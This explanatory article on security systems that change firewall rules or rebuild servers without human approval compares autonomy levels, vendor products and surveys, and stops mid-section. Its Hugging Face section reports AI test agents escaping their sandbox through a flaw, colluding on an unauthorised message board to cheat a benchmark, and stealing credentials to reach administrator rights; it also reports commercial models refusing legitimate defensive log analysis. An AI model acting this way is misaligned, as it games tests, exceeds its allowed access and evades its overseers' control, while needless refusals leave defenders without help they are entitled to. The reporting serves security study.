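# Security systems that change firewalls and replace environments without a human analyst

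## How security teams respond to an intrusion

Incident response means stopping an attack on a computer network and restoring the network to safe service. People make most of the decisions, and Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025) describe the work as still largely manual in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. Some security systems, however, can now take two of the more consequential steps without human approval. They rewrite the firewall rules that control which traffic may pass, and they build clean servers to replace those an intruder has taken over. Both steps are part of a longer procedure that human teams developed first.

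### The people and their tools

In a large organisation, a security operations centre (SOC) responds to intrusions. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, calls the SOC the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SOC may be staffed in-house, with people working shifts, or contracted to an outside firm. Its analysts assess alerts and decide how to respond.

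A detector is any system that raises an alert about a possible intrusion. Some detectors compare network traffic with the patterns of known attacks, while others run on a server or laptop (an "endpoint") and monitor the programs there. Many alerts are false positives, which means that something harmless triggered them, such as a backup job that looks like data theft. Larger teams also run software that gathers logs from many machines and filters them to a quantity people can read.

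When an alert arrives, someone has to decide whether it indicates an incident, and the rest of the response depends on that decision. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as anything observable on a system, down to a single login. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security policies.

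A firewall is a device or program that traffic between parts of a network must pass through. It checks each connection against a list of rules. Each rule specifies a source, a destination and a service, and whether to allow or deny that traffic. Port numbers identify services. For example, secure web pages usually use port 443.

### An example network

An invented online shop runs on four machines. Customers connect only to the web server. An application server behind it calculates prices and handles orders, and a database stores them. Administrators maintain these three machines from the fourth. The firewall between the machines allows only the following connections.

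| From | To | Port | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on the internet | Web server (10.0.1.10) | 443 | Browsing and ordering |
| Web server | Application server (10.0.2.10) | 8080 | Passing orders on |
| Application server | Database (10.0.3.10) | 5432 | Reading and storing orders |
| Administrators' machine (10.0.9.5) | All three servers | 22 | Maintenance |
| Web server | Any address on the internet | 443 | Software updates |

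The first four rows are protected traffic, which a response must never block. The fifth row allows the web server to reach the whole internet, although it only needs to reach one or two update sites.

An intruder has found a flaw in the shop's web software and used it to run a program on the web server. The program connects to the intruder's machine at 203.0.113.50 to collect instructions, and the overly broad fifth rule allows the connection. The intruder cannot reach the database directly, because no rule allows that, but can reach the application server, because the web server connects to it all day.

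This puts the shop in an awkward position. The protected traffic runs straight through the machine that the intruder holds.

### The six stages of response

Hammar and colleagues divide a response into six stages based on D3FEND, MITRE's public catalogue of defensive techniques. The table's last column adds what each stage depends on in practice.

| Stage | Complete when | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
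| Containment | The attack can no longer spread | Control of a point that the intruder's traffic must cross |
| Assessment | The team knows the attack's scope and severity | Logs from before and during the attack |
| Preservation | The team has secured the forensic evidence | Safe storage, and a machine that nobody has wiped yet |
| Eviction | The intruder has no access and no malicious program remains | A full list of the intruder's footholds and stolen passwords |
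| Hardening | The same attack would fail a second time | The cause of the break-in, and a fix for it |
| Restoration | Services run and users have access again | A clean backup or a reliable way to rebuild |

Much of the research on automated response relies on a mathematical form of these stages. The state of a response is a list of six digits, one per stage, each 0 while the stage is unfinished and 1 once it is done. An incident begins at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the recovery time T is the first step t at which the list reads (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). T counts actions, so unplugging a cable and rebuilding a server count the same. This makes T convenient for comparing plans, but it can't be used to predict when a shop can reopen.

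Their worked example is a Windows XP server infected with ransomware, and it takes six actions:

1. Disconnect the server's network cable and block the attackers' address at the firewall.
2. Search the network's traffic for other machines contacting that address.
3. Copy the server's hard drive bit for bit.
4. Wipe the drive, along with that of any other infected machine.
5. Move all the servers to an operating system that still receives security patches.
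6. Restore the data from a trusted backup.

A stage doesn't always take exactly one action, as it does in the example. A single filter can both contain a flood of junk traffic and evict the attacker, while removing a patient intruder with several footholds takes many actions. The order of the stages can also vary somewhat, but a team that wipes a disk before copying it permanently loses the evidence on it.

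In a network of several machines, each needs its own list. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) models a network this way. An untouched machine starts with all six digits at 1, and a compromised machine counts as safe only when all six of its digits reach 1. The defender never observes the true state and has to estimate it from alerts and logs. At the shop, the web server's list starts at zeros, and the team has to find out whether the application server's does too.

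### One night at the shop

The clock times here are as invented as the shop, and a real team could be quicker or a great deal slower.

At 02:00 a detector raises an alert because the web server is contacting 203.0.113.50, an address it has never contacted before, once a minute. The alert joins a queue, and an analyst opens it at 02:12. *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2023), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for civilian federal agencies, tells responders to rule out authorised activity, such as an administrator installing updates with remote tools. The shop's web server fetches updates at night, so the analyst phones the administrator on call and waits for an answer.

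At 02:25 the analyst learns that nobody has scheduled any work, declares an incident, and starts checking how far the intrusion has spread. The logs show two failed logins on the application server, both from the web server. By 02:40 the analyst has three options for containing the intruder.

The mildest response is to block only 203.0.113.50. Orders continue, but the intruder may have a second address ready, and CISA warns that some adversaries monitor defenders' measures and change their methods in response. A broader option is to block every connection that the web server starts, including those to the application server. Customers can then browse the shop but not buy anything. Neither option helps if the intruder has left a web shell, a hidden page that runs commands for whoever requests it, because the intruder can reach it through port 443, which customers also use. The remaining option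 is to cut the web server off from everything except the administrators' machine, which closes the shop.

CISA's list of factors to weigh at this point includes the harm to services, how long the containment will last, how complete it will be, and how it will affect the evidence. An analyst on the night shift can judge the last two, but someone else must decide whether to close the shop. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services, and that the response policy should state which roles may disconnect a machine. Here the head of operations has that authority and is asleep. Waiting for that person's decision is the longest delay before containment, and the intruder can keep working throughout.

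Approval arrives at 03:20, and by 03:25 a network engineer has changed the rules. The queue and the two telephone calls took up 65 of the 85 minutes since the alert. These times are made up, so the proportion isn't evidence, but the calls are fairly realistic. The analyst needed information that only the administrator had, and approval for a change the analyst had no authority to make.

The web server stays on because turning it off would erase its memory, and some malicious programs exist only there. The analyst copies the memory first and then the disk, finishing at 04:15. Assessment, which began with the logs at 02:25, then becomes the main task. CISA's questions for this stage include how the intruder got in, which accounts the intruder controls, whether the intruder has a way back in, and whether data has left the network. By 06:00 the team has found the flaw in the web software. It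 has also found that the intruder read a file containing the web server's password for the application server, so wiping only the web server would have left the intruder with a working password.

Wiping is irreversible, so the team waits again while the person leading the response confirms that the copies are readable. The team then wipes the disk and changes the password. Hardening means patching the flaw and narrowing the fifth firewall rule to the addresses of the update sites. Both steps change a live business system, so the team must also wait for the people who run the shop to agree.

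Restoring a system from a backup can bring back the intruder's program. If the intruder arrived three weeks ago, last week's backup contains it. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them, and checking the restored system again before it goes online. SecurityWeek's *Incident Response*, a trade-press summary of CISA's procedure, lists further work in the same phase, including testing, tightening security at the network's edge and watching for the attacker's reaction to containment. The shop's owner gives the last approval at 09:30, and customers can order again after six hours.

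Real recoveries tend to take much longer. Nelson and colleagues write that when the previous edition of their guide appeared in 2012, teams usually finished within a day or two, but that recovery now takes weeks or months in many cases. Hammar and colleagues cite a study that found response and recovery took 73 days on average.

### How automation entered

Automation took this work over in pieces, and each piece relieved people of something different.

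Intrusion prevention systems automated the blocking of single connections. An intrusion detection system compares traffic with attack patterns and raises an alert for a person to read. A prevention system makes the same comparison but sits in the path of the traffic, so it can drop a matching connection immediately. At the shop, such a system might have dropped the request that exploited the web software, if someone had already written a pattern for that flaw.

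Scripts then took over the routine steps. A playbook was originally a document listing the steps people should take in a given situation. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs the playbook as a program. When a certain alert arrives, the program looks up the suspicious address, opens a case, disables an account or changes a firewall rule. *Incident Response Automation*, a page from Vectra AI, which sells such tools, describes these scripts as predictable and easy to audit but brittle when conditions change. Hammar and colleagues, who have no SOAR product to sell, similarly object that experts must still write the playbooks, which fall behind as attacks and networks change.

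The first action in the ransomware example above is to unplug a network cable. Endpoint isolation has replaced this manual step. Security software on the machine can cut it off remotely by refusing all connections except the one to the software's own control server, and a detector can trigger this. Microsoft claims in *The agentic SOC* that its product disrupts ransomware in three minutes on average by isolating devices and users.

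Engineers who ran hundreds of servers grew tired of configuring them by hand and began to describe them in files from which software could build identical copies. This practice, called infrastructure as code, arose for reasons that had little to do with security, but it lets a response team rebuild a server with a program instead of slowly by hand. Someone still has to decide to replace the old server, and the files have to be free of the intruder's changes.

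All of these tools act on conditions that a person wrote beforehand. Research on machines that decide their own actions predates the current interest in language models. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, cite the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which programs found and exploited software flaws without human help. They date the larger change to the years from 2020, when researchers began connecting language models to outside information and tools.

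An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Since about 2024, researchers and vendors have been applying these agents to incident response, where they take over reading the evidence and choosing what to do next. At the shop, the analyst does this work between 02:25 and 02:40. Hammar and colleagues built their model to advise human operators, and in 2025 they judged the approach still largely academic, with an IBM product as an early exception. A year later, Gao and colleagues went further with agents that infer the attack, choose the actions and write the commands. The commands ran only in a digital twin, a working copy of a network where a response can be tried before anyone uses it on the real one.

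Microsoft uses fixed rules for automatic blocking when confidence is high, while its agents start out investigating under human supervision and gain more freedom to act as trust grows. Official guidance in the United States allows for either kind of automation. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting their technology contain and eradicate some threats automatically, but also recommend that incident handlers still be able to choose and carry out those actions by hand.

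## What it means to remove the analyst

At the invented shop, the intruder kept working while the head of operations slept, because nobody on duty could approve disconnecting the web server. A system with permission to act alone could have disconnected it shortly after 02:00. Vendors sell such systems as "autonomous", "agentic" or "AI-driven", but a buyer can't tell from these words whether a person must approve firewall changes.

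Zero-human remediation means that no person approves an individual action before it takes effect. People may still write the rules beforehand and read the log afterwards. Remediation covers everything from containment to restoration, so an organisation can have zero-human containment and leave all the later stages to its staff.

### Authority and autonomy

Authority is what a system may do, and autonomy is how independently it may do it. If the shop lets a program change any firewall rule, but the analyst must approve each change, the program has wide authority and almost no autonomy. If the program may only block single outside addresses for an hour each, but needs no approval, it has narrow authority and complete autonomy within it. In the second case, the shop has given the program a standing authorisation, which is advance permission for a whole class of actions. Only the second program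 performs zero-human remediation, and a single mistake by it would do far less harm than an analyst carelessly approving one sweeping change.

People can also be involved at different moments. They may approve each action before it happens, supervise with a veto so that the system goes ahead unless somebody stops it, or audit the record afterwards and reverse what they still can. Some systems run with no review at all, probably more often through neglect than by design. Only approval of each action falls outside zero-human remediation, because under the other arrangements a change would go through even if everyone were asleep.

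Security teams have borrowed a scale of five levels from self-driving cars. Here it is applied to the block on the intruder's address.

| Level | Who does what | The block on 203.0.113.50 |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | People do all the work | An engineer writes and enters the rule |
| L1, advisory | The system drafts, a person acts | The system suggests the rule and an engineer enters it |
| L2, supervised | The system acts after a person approves | The analyst clicks and the system enters the rule |
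| L3, conditional | The system acts within limits, people handle exceptions | The system blocks one address itself, but asks before isolating a server |
| L4, independent | The system acts, people audit | The system chooses and enters any rule, and the analyst reads the log in the morning |

Remediation without a human begins at L3. The scale has no separate level for a system that nobody reviews, so an L4 system is still classified as L4 even if nobody reads its log.

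Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, propose a very similar ladder and tie each level to a human role and a required degree of trust. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is less helpful because its meaning varies. According to the list of their levels in Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, Mohsin and colleagues use it for L3, one level above the one they define by human approval. The security company Darktrace uses it in a survey to mean approval, which is L2. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, recommends "human-in-the-loop frameworks" for AI in operations centres, but the phrase alone doesn't show whether blocking without approval would be acceptable.

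### Five kinds of action

A single autonomy level is too crude for a whole system, because one system does many things. A scheme written for security leaders sorts actions into five classes: reading data, writing (changes the system can undo itself), sending messages outside the team, spending money or other resources, and deleting. Deleting includes destroying anything that can be recovered only from a backup or by rebuilding it. Firewall changes and environment replacement each span several classes.

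| Step at the shop | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look through the logs and the current rules | Read | Nothing changes |
| Add a rule that blocks 203.0.113.50 | Write | Removing the new rule restores the old state |
| Remove the overly broad fifth rule | Delete | The rule comes back only from a saved copy |
| Rent and build a new web server | Spend | It uses money and computing quota |
| Direct customers to the new server | Write | The old server still exists and can take them back |
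| Email customers about the interruption | Send | Nobody can unsend an email |
| Wipe the old server | Delete | Its memory and disk are gone for good unless someone copied them |

Engineers can use the distinction between writing and deleting to set different levels of autonomy for different actions. A system that disables the fifth rule instead of removing it can reverse the change, so the shop could reasonably allow it more autonomy. When replacing a server, the shop might let the system build the new one at L4, move customers over at L3, and wipe the old one only at L2. This would keep most of the time saving and preserve the evidence.

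A reversible action can still do harm. If the system blocks the shop's card-payment company for 20 minutes, deleting the block restores the connection but doesn't bring back the customers who gave up and went elsewhere.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the shop's engineers wrote a script a year ago that blocks any outside address a detector identifies as an intruder's control server, and the head of operations approved it. Tonight the script blocks 203.0.113.50. This is zero-human remediation, even though it involves no AI, because no person decided to block this particular address. The head of operations approved a general rule when nobody had heard of the address, and nobody checked tonight whether it belongs to a supplier.

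Product labels can obscure how much control a human has over each action. D3 Security's *Incident Response & Orchestration*, a page about the company's own software, puts the fixed playbook at the lowest of four autonomy levels, below the level where an analyst approves every change. That order makes sense as a measure of how much the AI does, but a playbook that runs without an approval step gives the analyst less control over each action than the level ranked above it.

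A language model could replace the script and write its own rules within limits. It may deny traffic but never allow it, it may not touch protected traffic, and each rule expires after an hour. This system also runs without an analyst, but its designers have decided less in advance than the people who wrote the script. An engineer can read the script and work out what it will do with a given alert, but can learn from the limits only what the model can't do. Unless somebody also capped the number of rules, the model might block one address or ten thousand.

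A system that acts unless an analyst vetoes it still counts as zero-human remediation, because silence doesn't show that anyone reviewed the action. Suppose the system messages the analyst at 03:00 that it will isolate the web server in 30 seconds unless someone objects. On the night described earlier, 25 minutes passed before the analyst had opened the alert and ruled out scheduled work, so a 30-second window at that hour would only notify the analyst. With two hours in the middle of a working day, a person could read the proposal, check it and deliberately let it run, and that would be a human decision. But the record would look the same if the person was at lunch. A long window that someone reliably uses is still much better than a short one.

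The opposite difficulty arises when an analyst approves every proposal in two seconds out of habit. This is L2 rather than zero-human because the change waits for a click, even though the click may add only delay. If the analyst has never refused anything, either the system has always been right or the analyst has stopped reading, and nobody can tell which from the approval log. This is a weakness of the definition, which identifies who must act before a change takes effect but not whether that person thought about it. Counting only thoughtful approvals would be better in principle, but it would require a way to measure how carefully the analyst considered each proposal.

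In all four cases, people made the decisions in advance. They chose the detector, wrote the limits, picked the 30 seconds and gave the software an account on the firewall. The same is true at L4. "Zero-human" describes the individual action, but people still write the policy behind it. Those people may work for the vendor, and the customer may have adopted their policy without noticing.

### What vendors sell

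Microsoft added automatic attack disruption to its Defender security software in November 2022, according to Vumetric. The software combines alerts from devices, email and user accounts into one incident, works out which devices and accounts the attacker is using, and contains them without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, even the "Semi" automation level permits this. To exempt a group of devices, an administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises against for all but a few. Microsoft also says that containment of user accounts is on by default, so a customer can authorise account containment in advance by leaving the setting unchanged.

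Microsoft claims a precision of 99% or higher for containment, which means that at most about one action in a hundred affects something harmless. The company calculates this from its own production data. Precision doesn't count the attacks that the software missed. Staff can undo every automatic action, and they can exclude particular accounts, devices and addresses. Microsoft says that an extension called predictive shielding can also restrict accounts before anyone has seen suspicious activity on them, if an intruder has probably stolen their passwords.

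Microsoft showcases an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which its software isolated an employee's computer 128 seconds after the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the software spent 102 of those seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response, 14 starting the action and 12 carrying it out. No analyst acted during that time. Microsoft selected this one success, and the 128 seconds exclude the time between the user opening the malicious file and the first alert, which could have been up to 53 minutes. The isolation also expires automatically, and it works only on workstations, so it would not have cut off the shop's web server.

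Darktrace's Autonomous Response product can block one kind of connection, quarantine a device, or restrict a device to the traffic that the software considers normal for it. It can also instruct another company's firewall to block specific addresses. At the shop, restricting the web server to normal traffic would probably stop the calls to 203.0.113.50 and let orders through, but the intruder could still reach the application server along the path that orders take. Customers can choose "Human Confirmation" mode or let the product act alone, and they can limit it to certain hours, devices or events. Darktrace claims that many customers switch to full autonomy within weeks. It also claims that 85% of its customers deploy detection and autonomous response together, but that figure doesn't measure how many have left confirmation mode.

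Companies that specialise in firewall rules have been more cautious. FireMon, which sells software for managing them, announced agents in October 2026 that investigate a request for access, recommend rules and prepare the changes across several devices. According to Help Net Security's *FireMon Agentic AI helps teams investigate access and prepare policy changes*, the agents save nothing until a person accepts the proposal. Accepting it stores the planned change but doesn't install it on a firewall. That is L1, and the AI is off until customers switch it on.

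Astelia went further in November 2026, with an agent that blocks the network path to a vulnerable server before anyone has attacked it. According to Help Net Security's *Astelia blocks attack paths to vulnerabilities without waiting for patches*, the agent applies rules by itself within policies that the customer sets, which makes it L3. Customers can still require approval for particular actions or parts of the network. The agent adds rules to intrusion prevention systems and web application firewalls, which inspect the content of web requests. Rules for ordinary network firewalls are only planned. Astelia claims that it can roll back every change, and that in one company it narrowed about 40 million vulnerabilities to fewer than 2,000 that an attacker could reach.

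None of these four vendors lists an action that builds a replacement environment. Their products mostly harden the network or contain intruders, and people do the rebuilding.

### What organisations switch on

TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mondoo, describes an "enormous gap" between what autonomous remediation can do and what organisations let it do. Several surveys from 2026 support this, though their estimates of its size differ.

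Darktrace surveyed 1,500 professionals for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of the respondents, 14% reported that AI in their operations centre could act independently, including some remediation, and another 70% allowed it to act only with human approval. Chief information security officers were more likely to report independent action (18%) than threat analysts (9%). The analysts work closer to the tools, so their estimate may be more accurate.

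Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of 500 CISOs by Kai, another vendor, in which 32% allowed automated remediation without human approval. But Kai's survey focused on managing known vulnerabilities, where remediation often means installing a patch. Letting software do that is a smaller step than letting it cut off a server during an attack.

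Vectra AI cites a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB conducted for an AI vendor. Of those surveyed, 40% ran AI in their operations centre. Within that group, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, and another 13% also allowed medium-risk ones. Together, these two groups make up about 17% of everyone surveyed, which is close to Darktrace's 14% but represents only about 43 respondents.

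The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, comes closest to an independent view, although a vendor also sponsored its AI survey. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 practitioners whose organisations all used AI or planned to.

| Survey | Share that allows action without approval | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | 14% of respondents | "Some remediation" may be very minor |
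| Kai | 32% of CISOs | Concerns vulnerabilities more than intrusions |
| ViB | 43% of those running AI | Small sample |
| SANS | 7% of those using AI call it "fully autonomous" | Respondents rated their own deployments |

Bromiley also found that 39% of practitioners used AI for automated incident response, while 37% were confident in its incident-response decisions without human involvement. 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. Bromiley attributes the rise to wider deployment exposing more failures. That seems plausible and would also explain why organisations that have already bought the tools hesitate to remove the approval step. In Darktrace's survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could explain its outputs better.

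Security teams often buy a tool without coming to rely on it. The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026) reports that 79% of operations centres used AI or machine learning, but only 36% had built it into a defined workflow. Dropzone AI, a vendor, quotes a Gartner estimate from June 2026 that stand-alone AI agents for operations centres had reached 1% to 5% of their market. A year earlier, 42% of security leaders had told Gartner that they were piloting or using agents for detection and response, according to MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025). Pilots presumably account for much of the difference between the two Gartner figures.

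These figures count rewriting a firewall rule and quarantining an email together, so the share of organisations that let software rewrite firewall rules without approval is probably lower than 14%. But surveys about AI may undercount simpler kinds of containment that involve no human, because respondents who say a person approves everything the AI does may not be thinking of features that are on by default in their company's security software.

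### The "pipe dream" objection

The best-known objection to this idea comes from Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *The “Autonomous SOC” Is A Pipe Dream*, which Forrester published in October 2022, she argued that no security operations centre would ever run without people.

Mellen's case drew partly on the common complaint that scripts suit simple, repeatable processes and fail when conditions change. Even a script that closes departing employees' accounts may lock out a chief executive if nobody checks that the people listed have really left. Each additional step also narrows the cases that a script fits. In her example, a script isolates a computer, checks a suspicious file, confirms that it is malicious, deletes it, deletes the email that brought it and blocks the sender. If each of those six steps suited 80% of the cases that reached it, the whole script would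 suit only about 26%. Mellen observed that teams struggled to get much value from more than five to ten such playbooks.

Language models weaken this part of the argument, because an agent can skip a step that doesn't fit or choose another. But they also introduce a problem that scripts didn't have. Vectra AI quotes Mellen in August 2026: "It's difficult to trust a technology that won't always answer in the same way." ReversingLabs' *Why GenAI fails at full SOC automation* summarises a later Forrester research note by Mellen and Rowan Curran, which likewise concluded that AI tools were too limited to make security decisions autonomously.

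The rest of her argument, which concerned attackers, has held up better. A computer could beat Garry Kasparov because both sides in chess follow the rules, whereas attackers look for whatever the defender's tools were not designed to notice, or attack the tools themselves. But human analysts miss things too. Her argument shows that an organisation needs people who can deal with surprises, but not that one of them must approve every blocked address. Mellen was criticising the idea of a security system that its owner could set up and forget. Her position and Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, released a month after her post, can both be sound.

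Vendors have since made bolder claims. Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs, titled a 2026 report *The Dream Is Real*, drawing on a survey of 400 professionals by the research firm Omdia. *Building a Trusted Autonomous SOC Beyond Human Scale*, written by Mitra for Splunk, reports that 56% of organisations believed they could have a fully autonomous operations centre within three years. This forecast comes from prospective buyers and was published by a company that hopes to supply them. 84% described their present approach as AI-assisted or AI-augmented. According to Vectra AI, engineers who run AI security agents at a large online platform said at the 2026 Black Hat security conference that they had abandoned unconstrained autonomy for a design that keeps the agents within set bounds.

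## The argument from speed

Many people in the field want to drop the approval step despite these reservations, and their main reason is speed. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks now move faster than people can approve a response.
2. Delay lets the intruder do more damage.
3. Automatic action is accurate enough.
4. Organisations should therefore remove the analyst.

All three premises are plausible for ransomware on one employee's laptop but much less plausible for a payment gateway, the system that handles all of a shop's card payments. The conclusion still covers both cases.

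### How fast attacks move

Security companies measure breakout time, the interval between an intruder taking over one machine and reaching a second. CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects and blocks intruders, reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* that the average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

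At the invented shop, the analyst had only just ruled out scheduled work 29 minutes after the alert, and the firewall rules changed 56 minutes after that. The average intruder would have been much faster. But much of the delay came from waiting for the head of operations. An analyst authorized to disconnect the web server could have done so at 02:26. If the alert had come at the moment of the break-in, that would have been slightly ahead of the average intruder, but nobody could have approved anything within 27 seconds.

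AI agents can also carry out the later stages of an attack quickly. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the cloud security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. An attacker exploited a flaw in a public programming notebook, and what Sysdig called an AI-led operation then stole passwords and copied a database, all in under an hour. The operation spread its requests over 11 internet addresses, so blocking one address, the shop's mildest option, would have achieved little.

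### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack by AI agents so far hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describes the benchmark as a set of 898 real vulnerabilities assembled by a team led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking software. The agents ran in sandboxes, closed environments that could fetch software packages through a server called Artifactory but were not supposed to reach the internet.

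According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to escape. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions to the test and tried to steal them. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The research model did most of the work.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt’s (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

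Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or almost four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face's systems. They then uploaded a dataset with settings that made Hugging Face's software read out files from its own machine, including passwords. A second flaw let them run commands on the workers, the programs that process uploaded datasets.

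The times below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's report. A cluster is a group of servers that software manages as one.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 19:53 | The agents gain full control of a server, and then of eleven |
| 21:23 | They join the company's private network with a stolen key |
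| 22:43 | One stolen password gives them administrator rights over several clusters |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cut network access |

OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 workers and took less than 13 hours to get from the first worker to administrator rights across several clusters. They read five datasets connected with the benchmark and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents could have done far more damage, but a Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that they had issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

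Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of the attack to a language model that sorts security signals and connects related ones. But the system gave the alert too low a priority, as Evron heard from the team and reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*. Hatagale adds that the system failed to page the staff on call. noze instead writes that nothing connected the signals during the attack, but Hatagale's version fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure. Either way, the agents operated undisturbed for most of a weekend.

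The security team then cut network access, closed the two flaws, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the compromised servers. Rob Lee of SANS, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, estimates that the team rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure. The agents had scattered pieces of benchmark code that looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and the team rebuilt anything it couldn't confirm was clean.

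The team also wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack, but the first commercial models it tried, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying those commands from an attacker writing them. The Stack quotes Anthropic as saying it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless.

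The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of days. People noticed the refusal and found another model. An automated responder with no analyst would need that substitute built in. As far as anyone has reported, the refusals delayed the reconstruction but not the decision to cut network access.

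### Whether faster containment would have helped

The agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of a server, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026). That puts the foothold at about 15:00 on Saturday. Even the shop's slow night team needed only 85 minutes to contain its intruder. If somebody at Hugging Face had been paged urgently that afternoon, they would have had time to read the evidence, telephone a manager and disconnect the workers before the agents gained full control at 19:53.

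The agents' last action came 39 and a half hours after they obtained administrator rights. Approval didn't cause this delay, since nobody on call had received a proposal to approve. Hugging Face responded by making sure that a high-severity alert pages a person within minutes on any day of the week.

Automatic containment might not have helped either. A system that acts only on high-priority alerts would not have acted on this one. A system with permission to isolate a single worker on weaker evidence could have acted on Saturday afternoon, and isolating a worker by mistake would have done little harm because Hugging Face has many. But the agents would probably have come back through another worker, because several agents had learned the same technique and the flaw was still open. They also sent commands through more than 100 single-use web addresses, public text-sharing sites, and datasets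 on Hugging Face. Hatagale points out that closing one of these channels only moved the traffic to another.

Stopping the agents for good meant either suspending dataset processing for all customers or revoking the password that gave access to several clusters. Revoking the password was probably more valuable, provided a person or an automated system did it before 22:43. Once the agents used that password, they became administrators of two clusters within one second.

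Faster containment would have helped. OpenAI dates the theft of one private archive of benchmark material to 12 July, after the agents had become administrators. Cutting them off on Saturday evening would probably have prevented that theft and much of the rebuilding. A destructive intruder could have used those 39 and a half hours to wipe the clusters. But in this case, a working pager would have alerted staff soon enough.

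OpenAI had even more time. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took the server offline, fixed the problems they had found and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs.

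The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had plenty of time and made a bad decision. A fixed rule that stopped any test whose agents scanned the network might have prevented the incident. That is a reason to take some decisions away from people, but it is unrelated to their speed. Such a rule would also have interrupted many legitimate tests, because scanning is a normal part of testing attack skills.

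In other cases the victim notices nothing. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed, and removing an approval step saves no time when there is no alert to respond to.

### What a delay costs

Acting without waiting for an analyst can prevent only the damage an intruder would do during the wait. Ransomware that is already encrypting files does more harm every minute, but an intruder who has been quietly reading email for three months will probably do little extra harm in the next hour. At Hugging Face, the harm from waiting rose sharply on Saturday evening, when the agents went from controlling one server to administering several clusters.

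Waiting can even be useful, because a team that cuts off one foothold before finding the others may warn an intruder who can switch to a different one. At the shop, for example, the team learned only later that the intruder had read a password for the application server. A team that watches for another hour may do better than one that acts immediately, although this is dangerous if the intruder is close to something valuable.

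### Why most alerts are false

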